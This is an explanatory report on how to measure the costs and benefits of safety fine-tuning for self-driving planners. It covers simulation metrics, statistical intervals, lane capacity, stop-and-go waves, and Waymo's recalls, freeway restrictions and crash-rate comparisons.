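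Cautious traffic was more dangerous for this planner than aggressive traffic. The copies of itself it trained with drove assertively, so it had presumably never learned what to do when another driver hesitates. A developer who tests only with hostile drivers would miss this weakness. The weakness matters particularly for a fleet that has just become more cautious, because its cars will meet each other.

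The same results show why collisions per scene are not enough. A simple planner that follows its lane and keeps its distance caused collisions in only 1.7% of the scenes with rule-based traffic, compared with 4.0% for the self-play planner. But it reached its goal in just 15.4% of them. Per 100 goals reached, it caused 11 collisions and the self-play planner 5, so the ranking reverses. (This overstates the difference somewhat, because a car that runs out of time may have covered most of the distance.)

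The difficulty of the test scenes can also reverse how planners rank. In traffic made up of rule-based drivers, the self-play planner clearly beat PDM-Closed in the difficult scenes, but PDM-Closed scored higher in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, 63.7 to 58.8.

### Ruling out chance

Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scene five times with the same random seed, using an identical command for two of the runs. They got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. A single run of each scene is therefore only one sample of the possible outcomes.

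Results also vary between training runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of planners with the same settings and the same four seeds, and the two sets' rates of very costly drives differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement they were trying to measure. The improvement is still probably real, because with ten seeds per method its 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points. To calculate the interval, they drew ten seeds with replacement from each method's ten, computed the difference between the methods, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the differences. Resampling only the test scenes would have left out the variation between training runs.

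The baseline planner should be chosen with the same care. On the racetrack, 8.0% of drives with Tetteh and Fleming's method had a very high cost, compared with 2.5% for a baseline with matching training settings and 18.3% for one with different settings. The method therefore looks harmful against the first baseline and helpful against the second.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the effect. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their planners five times and tested each three times, a sensible minimum for differences of several points. For rare events, the distance driven matters more than the number of repetitions. If a planner has no collisions in 1,000 kilometres, its true rate could still be about 3 per 1,000 kilometres.

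### A before-and-after report

Here is such a report for an invented planner. The developer trained the planner five times by imitation, then fine-tuned each of the five versions for safety. Each version drove 4,000 closed-loop scenes before fine-tuning and 4,000 after, for a total of 20,000 drives before and 20,000 after. The human driver had covered 250 metres in each scene, and the simulated traffic reacted to the planner.

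| Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the human driver's distance | 95% | 85% | −10 (−12 to −8) |
| Scenes with under 20% of that distance | 1.2% | 4.0% | +2.8 (+1.9 to +3.7) |
| At-fault collisions per 1,000 scenes | 18.8 | 10.6 | −8.2 (−11.5 to −4.8) |
| All collisions per 1,000 scenes | 23.8 | 17.0 | −6.8 (−9.8 to −3.7) |
| All collisions per 100 km | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 (−3.4 to −0.6) |
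| – hit by another vehicle, per 100 km | 2.1 | 3.0 | +0.9 (−0.1 to +1.9) |
| All collisions per 100 km, second traffic model | 12.1 | 11.4 | −0.7 (−2.4 to +1.0) |
| Road departures per 100 km | 4.0 | 2.1 | −1.9 (−2.8 to −1.0) |
| Braking above 4 m/s², per 100 km | 31 | 44 | +13 (+8 to +18) |

The intervals come from the differences between each fine-tuned planner and its own starting point. For all collisions per 100 kilometres, the five reductions are 0.6, 3.3, 2.9, 1.5 and 1.7. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation s is 1.09. With five pairs, the interval is the mean ± 2.78·s/√5, or 2.0 ± 1.4.

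An announcement that at-fault collisions per scene fell by 43% would be true, but all collisions per kilometre fell by only 20%, and with the second traffic model the developer can't be sure they fell at all. The car also brakes hard more often, which may be why other vehicles hit it more often.

The results by difficulty show where the lost progress went:

| Scenes | Distance before | Distance after | Collisions per 100 km before | Collisions per 100 km after |
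|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 96% | 86% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Difficult (20%) | 91% | 81% | 30.2 | 17.9 |

Nearly all the collisions that disappeared were in difficult scenes, yet the car slowed down just as much in ordinary ones.

For the last part, the developer ran both versions at several levels of caution. The original planner kept its paths and simply drove them more slowly, and the new one used different speed settings. These are the collisions per 100 kilometres at each level of progress:

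| Share of the human driver's distance | Original planner | Fine-tuned planner |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0 | – |
| 90% | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| 85% | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 7.9 |

Slowing the original planner to 85% of its speed would have reduced the collision rate from 10.0 to 8.9 per 100 kilometres. Slower driving therefore accounts for 1.1 of the 2.0 collisions avoided per 100 kilometres. Better driving accounts for at most 0.9, which could be due to chance in a test of this size. The developer should not release this version. Its gains in difficult scenes are worth keeping, so the next step is to repeat the fine-tuning while keeping ordinary driving unchanged, then test the new version over more kilometres and with both traffic models.

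## Watching the effects on traffic and in robotaxi service

Tests before release mostly measure the drawbacks of caution for the car and its passenger. Caution also hinders other road users, because a car that keeps a longer gap takes up more of its lane, and a car that stops may block it completely.

### How longer gaps lower the capacity of a lane

The capacity of a lane is the largest number of cars that can pass a point in an hour. Suppose every car drives at speed v and keeps a time gap T, meaning that its front reaches any point T seconds after the rear of the car ahead has left it. Each car then needs v·T metres for the gap and L metres for itself, so

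capacity = 3,600 · v / (v·T + L) cars per hour.

This example uses a motorway speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 7 metres for L, which covers the car and the short distance drivers leave even at a standstill. Increasing the gap from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds raises the space each car needs from 43 to 67 metres and cuts the number of cars the lane carries from about 2,510 to about 1,610 an hour.

In mixed traffic, an ordinary car takes 1.43 seconds to pass a point and a cautious one takes 2.23. If a fifth of the cars are cautious, the average rises to 1.59 seconds and capacity falls by 10%.

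| Share of cars with the longer gap | Capacity, cars per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,510 | – |
| 1% | 2,500 | −0.6% |
| 5% | 2,440 | −3% |
| 20% | 2,260 | −10% |
| 50% | 1,960 | −22% |
| 100% | 1,610 | −36% |

Lane capacity depends more on the gap than on speed. If all cars kept the 1.2-second gap but slowed to 15 m/s, the lane would carry 2,160 cars an hour, only 14% fewer, although every trip would take twice as long.

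The lower capacity doesn't matter on a quiet road with 1,500 cars an hour, because they all fit into the lane with either gap. If 2,400 cars an hour want to use the lane, they all get through with ordinary drivers, but when a fifth of the cars keep the longer gap, a queue grows by about 140 cars an hour. A driver who joins it after an hour waits nearly four minutes. Drivers in the next lane may also cut into the longer gaps, and each time the cautious car has to drop back again.

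Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set time gap to the car ahead, is the nearest thing to a field test of this calculation. In *Impacts of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Freeway Traffic Flow*, Shladover, Su and Lu (2012) simulated motorway traffic using the gaps that members of the public had chosen in a road experiment. They found that ACC was unlikely to change capacity much. Cars that also exchanged data by radio could follow more closely, and they raised capacity greatly once they made up a moderate to high share of traffic. The 10% loss therefore results from a particular choice of gap and is not inherent to automation.

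### When a longer gap helps

Traffic flow depends on more than capacity, because dense traffic tends to form stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and far enough back a car comes to a halt. Over 20 cars, a 0.5 m/s dip in speed grows to 3.4 m/s if each car amplifies it by 10%, but shrinks to 0.06 m/s if each car weakens it by 10%.

A simple model shows how the gap affects this. Suppose a car accelerates by

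k₁·(s − s₀ − T·v) + k₂·(u − v),

where s is the distance to the car ahead, s₀ the distance it keeps at a standstill, and u the speed of the car ahead. The first part corrects the gap and the second matches the other car's speed. Small waves never grow from one car to the next if

k₁·T² + 2·k₂·T ≥ 2.

With k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, the left side is 1.34 for a gap of 1.2 seconds and 2.4 for a gap of 2.0 seconds. The cautious car, with the 2.0-second gap, damps waves, while the car with the 1.2-second gap amplifies them. A longer gap can therefore make traffic smoother while lowering a lane's theoretical capacity.

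Raising k₂ to 0.8 also damps the waves without the longer gap, because it brings the left side of the condition to 2.06 at 1.2 seconds. The car then responds more strongly whenever the car ahead changes speed, which its passenger may notice. The model leaves out reaction delay, and any delay makes the condition harder to meet.

Cars on sale have failed this kind of test. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, collected more than 1,200 miles of car-following data from seven car models with ACC. They fitted a similar equation to each and found that all seven amplified traffic waves.

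Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) showed the opposite effect in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. More than 20 cars followed one another around a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed without any obstacle. One car then switched to a controller that held a steady speed and let the gap ahead of it grow and shrink. The waves died down, and total fuel use fell by up to 40%.

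This is good evidence that a single careful car can improve traffic for everybody behind it, but weaker evidence about planners trained for safety, because nobody could overtake or cut in on the track and the researchers had designed the controller to damp waves. A planner that brakes harder and more often after safety training would start waves instead. Developers who want this benefit should put the planner in a line of simulated cars, slow the leader briefly, and check whether the dip in speed is smaller behind the planner than ahead of it.

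### What one stationary car costs a street

Robotaxis are still too rare to lower the capacity of a motorway noticeably, but a single one can hold up traffic on a city street. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's whole fleet numbered 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. That is an average of about 300 in each of the 15 metropolitan areas Waymo serves.

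Suppose a robotaxi waits for three minutes behind the double-parked van, and nobody can get past. Ten cars a minute arrive behind it, and once it moves, the street can carry 30 a minute. The queue reaches 30 cars and then takes another 1.5 minutes to clear. Their total delay is the area of a triangle 4.5 minutes long and 30 cars high, or 67.5 car-minutes, while the robotaxi's passenger is delayed by three minutes.

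Because a longer wait makes the queue both longer and slower to clear, a six-minute wait causes four times the delay of a three-minute one, or 270 car-minutes. Measures such as route progress and average speed include the robotaxi's own delay but not the delay to vehicles behind it. A developer who cares about throughput should therefore also record how long the car is stopped in a traffic lane and how many vehicles are waiting behind it.

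Operators publish few records of this kind, so the evidence about blocked streets comes from complaints and official files. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN review of city complaints, police reports, lawsuits and videos covering hundreds of incidents. San Francisco officials said police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Officials in Austin said Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. A cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she attributes to a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

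During a power cut across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos froze at once. The local news site SFist reported that the cars were requesting confirmation at intersections from remote staff. Remote confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it works badly when a whole fleet needs it in the same hour.

Waymo replied to CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but a fleet with millions of rides could still cause serious disruption every day. Minutes of blocked traffic per 1,000 kilometres driven would be better evidence than either the complaints or the reply.

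California has since allowed local officials to declare a temporary zone around an emergency. Driverless cars must leave the zone and stay out, under the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars. Planners must handle this situation, since a car that stops in the zone when it is unsure would break the order to leave.

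### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

In late 2025, Waymo said it had made its cars "confidently assertive". Bindley told NPR that a senior product director had explained to her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Early Waymos had given way at four-way stops, but the newer ones were more likely to go if they had arrived first.

Waymo itself judged that its cars had been too cautious for the streets around them. It published no measurements of the disruption before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much time the change saved other drivers.

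People soon complained about Waymos changing lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped one after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Under California law at the time, an officer could not ticket a car without a driver. Waymo maintained that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and had not intended to make them bend any.

An illegal U-turn doesn't save other drivers any time, so it is hard to explain as a tradeoff for smoother traffic. It could be a side effect of training the car to be more assertive, or the car could have missed the sign, as it might have done before that training. Public accounts don't describe the software in enough detail to tell which.

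### The feature that drove past school buses

A recall from the same months gives much more detail about a conflict between waiting and moving. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In some cases, Waymos stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for the school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

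These features caused no such problem until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as impeding a bus. Testing only the rules for waiting would have revealed nothing new, because those rules had not changed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new predictions |
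| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. Under its remedy, a car stopped for a bus with flashing lights stays put, even if it is in another vehicle's way. nuTonomy similarly ranked rules to decide how its cars pass a parked vehicle.

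The update did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026 and has not yet determined a cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Either the repair was incomplete or there is a second cause.

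The recall filing doesn't mention the "confidently assertive" change, so the case doesn't show that the general change in driving style played a part. But the feature has a similar purpose, to keep the car from getting in the way, and the case shows how such a feature can override a reason to wait.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025, and problems followed soon after. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, lists 13 events on three days. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where people were working on 18 May.

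Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car drove dangerously because it was avoiding those other hazards. An extra penalty for getting close to other vehicles could make this failure more common, since a closed lane is often the emptiest one.

The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. This kind of caution has little effect on ordinary driving. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that passengers in Phoenix got freeway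 routes back on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

Waymos were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in another three on 9 November, when the cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the recall documents that Rivers describes and the timing in local reports fit the 9th better.) Another Waymo briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

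The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), a DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones after earlier corrective action. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. It said the pause was to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

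On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls:

- The recall for closed freeway lanes covers all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents and had no finished remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways.
- The recall for manual traffic control concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed that update on 6 November.

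A separate recall in May concerned flooding. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Measured by speed, this would count as cautious driving, although the only safe action was to stop.

No public evidence shows that the assertive setting caused any of these failures. The filing about the spring construction-zone events gives other causes and doesn't mention the setting, and the accounts of the November recalls don't connect them to it. Outsiders can't see which changes were in each release, so a link remains possible, particularly for the car that tried to pass the police, but inferring one from the order of events is a guess.

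### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The freeway failures did not injure anyone, and the crash figures for ordinary streets are very good. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of fault, or 841 fewer than expected for human drivers. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, or 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

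For crashes with a serious injury, the reduction was 95%, but this figure is based on very few crashes. In the version up to March 2026, Waymo gave a reduction of 94%, or 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three actual crashes where 50 would be expected. Allowing only for chance, a count of three is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 82%, which would still be a large improvement, to 99%.

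The published reduction in serious-injury crashes was 91% when Bindley described the more assertive driving in late 2025, and both 2026 figures were higher. If that change had made serious crashes much more common, the figure would probably have fallen. But each figure covers all driving up to its date, so older miles dilute the effect of recent changes, and a moderate increase in serious crashes could go unnoticed for a long time.

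These comparisons are limited as evidence about caution in two ways. The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page are for surface streets, so they don't cover freeway driving, where the DMV found an imminent hazard. And a low injury rate doesn't show that the cars gave up progress to achieve it. Automation would avoid many crashes that people cause by driving drunk or looking at a phone, without driving more slowly than a sober, attentive person.

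Results by crash type are more informative. An earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. A planner that waits for a clear gap before turning could produce this pattern, but so could one that detects people and vehicles sooner.

Rear-end collisions are the crashes most likely to result from too much caution. About 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally, according to an analysis by the lobby group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The figure comes from a copy of a news article, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), so it should be used with some care.

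A high share of rear-end crashes doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of them. Let x be Waymo's total crash rate divided by the human rate. If rear-end crashes are 80% of Waymo's crashes and 30% of human drivers', Waymo's rear-end rate is 0.80·x / 0.30, or about 2.7·x, times the human rate. It is higher than the human rate only if Waymo's total crash rate is less than 62.5% below that of human drivers. If the 80% share also held for injury crashes, where x is 0.18, Waymo would have about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as human drivers. Its high rear-end share would then mostly be due to the larger drop in other crashes.

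That calculation mixes two kinds of crashes. The 80% comes from all the crashes that Waymo reports to the government, including minor bumps that a human driver might never report, and the human figure probably misses many of those. The calculation also doesn't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, or whether it had braked unexpectedly. At-fault counts would leave out most crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind. To find out whether caution provokes these crashes, an analyst would need the braking record before every impact from behind, for both Waymos and human drivers on the same streets.

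The advocacy group also found that 45% of the reported crashes involved a Waymo without passengers. These cars had nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver, so the overall reduction in injury crashes probably looks somewhat larger than it would with equal occupancy. This difference can't explain the reduction in injured pedestrians.

Averages also don't show whether a robotaxi drove safely in a particular case. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both federal agencies are investigating.

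### Trip times

There seem to be no published measurements comparing how long robotaxi and human-driven trips take over the same route at the same time. Before Waymo began using freeways, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about slow trips, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. These complaints show that the trips took longer than a taxi's, but not that the planner was too cautious.

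Comparing total trip times can overstate the delay caused by a robotaxi's driving if the robotaxi also takes a slower route. On a 15-kilometre trip, for example, a taxi that covers 12 kilometres on the freeway at 100 km/h and the rest on city streets at 30 km/h arrives after about 13 minutes. A robotaxi that has to stay on city streets takes 30 minutes even if it drives exactly like the taxi. If it also drives 10% more slowly, it takes about 33 minutes. The route then accounts for 17 of the 20 extra minutes and the planner for three.

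The route restriction can itself be a form of caution, and passengers lose the time whether or not it is. But fine-tuning the planner for city streets would not recover those 17 minutes. That would require a planner safe enough for the freeway and the regulator's agreement.

To compare trip times fairly, researchers could send a robotaxi and a human-driven car along the same streets about a minute apart, swapping which one goes first. Suppose the difference in trip time has a standard deviation of three minutes because of traffic lights and other chance events. Measuring the average difference to within half a minute, with 95% confidence, would then take about 140 pairs (1.96 × 3 / 0.5, squared). A university or a city could do this in a few weeks without any data from the operator. The test would cover the whole system, including pick-up and drop-off if the researchers timed them, and they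 could also record where along the route the robotaxi lost time.

### Why service records cannot isolate fine-tuning

If a fleet gets more complaints about blocked streets in the year after its operator retrains the planner, the retraining may have made the cars more hesitant, but the fleet will also have changed in other ways. Waymo's recall filings show how quickly a fleet changes.

| Filing | Vehicles covered | Changes to software and routes around that time |
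|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Concerns software from before November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | New predictions in August, school-bus update in November, freeway rides begin |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Freeways paused in May, construction-zone update in June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Update for manual traffic control, freeways closed again |

The first row comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The filings don't all cover the same kind of vehicle, and the July one includes only cars capable of driverless freeway trips, so they show the fleet's growth only approximately. If every car blocked a lane once a month, the monthly total of blockages would have risen from 1,212 to 4,488 without any car driving worse. Dividing by the distance driven removes the effect of fleet size, but expanding to new cities and roads can also change the rate.

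A single release can also contain several changes. The update that corrected the school-bus feature included other changes to how the car behaves around stopped buses. If violations had stopped afterwards, it would have been impossible to tell from the record which change was responsible. The same applies to the summer update for construction zones, which came with better information about closures and more remote assistance.

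Another difficulty is that cars with the same software make the same mistake in the same place. Seven Waymos entered Bay Area construction lanes on one day in May. They may all have met the same cones, so counting them as seven independent failures makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparisons between periods are safer if analysts count each closure once and separately report how many cars entered it.

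An operator could isolate the effect of fine-tuning with a randomised trial. It would install the fine-tuned planner in a random half of its cars in a city, keep the old planner in the other half, and compare the two groups over the same weeks with everything else the same. A car's planner should not affect which trips it gets, because otherwise the fine-tuned cars might get easier routes.

Even then, injury crashes are too rare to show the difference. Detecting a 20% reduction with reasonable certainty takes about 350 crashes with the old planner. (If N is that number of crashes, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard deviation, so 0.2·N = 2.8·√(1.8·N), which gives N ≈ 353.) At 0.7 crashes per million miles, each planner would need to drive more than 500 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million between April and June 2026, so a trial with the whole fleet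 would take around five years, and the company will have replaced both planners many times by then.

Frequent events are far more practical to measure. If the car brakes hard once every 100 miles, the same calculation requires about 35,000 miles per version, which half the fleet drives in a few hours. The trial should still last a few weeks to include bad weather, weekends and unusual traffic. An operator can also compare trip time on the same streets, requests for remote help, and the minutes a car stands in a lane with others waiting behind it. These measures would show most of the drawbacks of safety training for passengers and traffic. The simulated tests would still have to supply most of the evidence on rare collisions.

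A trial that gives some of a city's robotaxis the cautious planner and the rest the bolder one misses effects that both groups share. If cautious cars slow a street, the bolder cars behind them slow down too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. To measure throughput, the operator would have to switch its entire fleet in a city between the two planners from week to week and compare overall traffic. With a few hundred robotaxis among all of a city's cars, the effect would probably be too small to detect except on the streets where robotaxis are most common, which are also where the city would have most reason to ask for the results.
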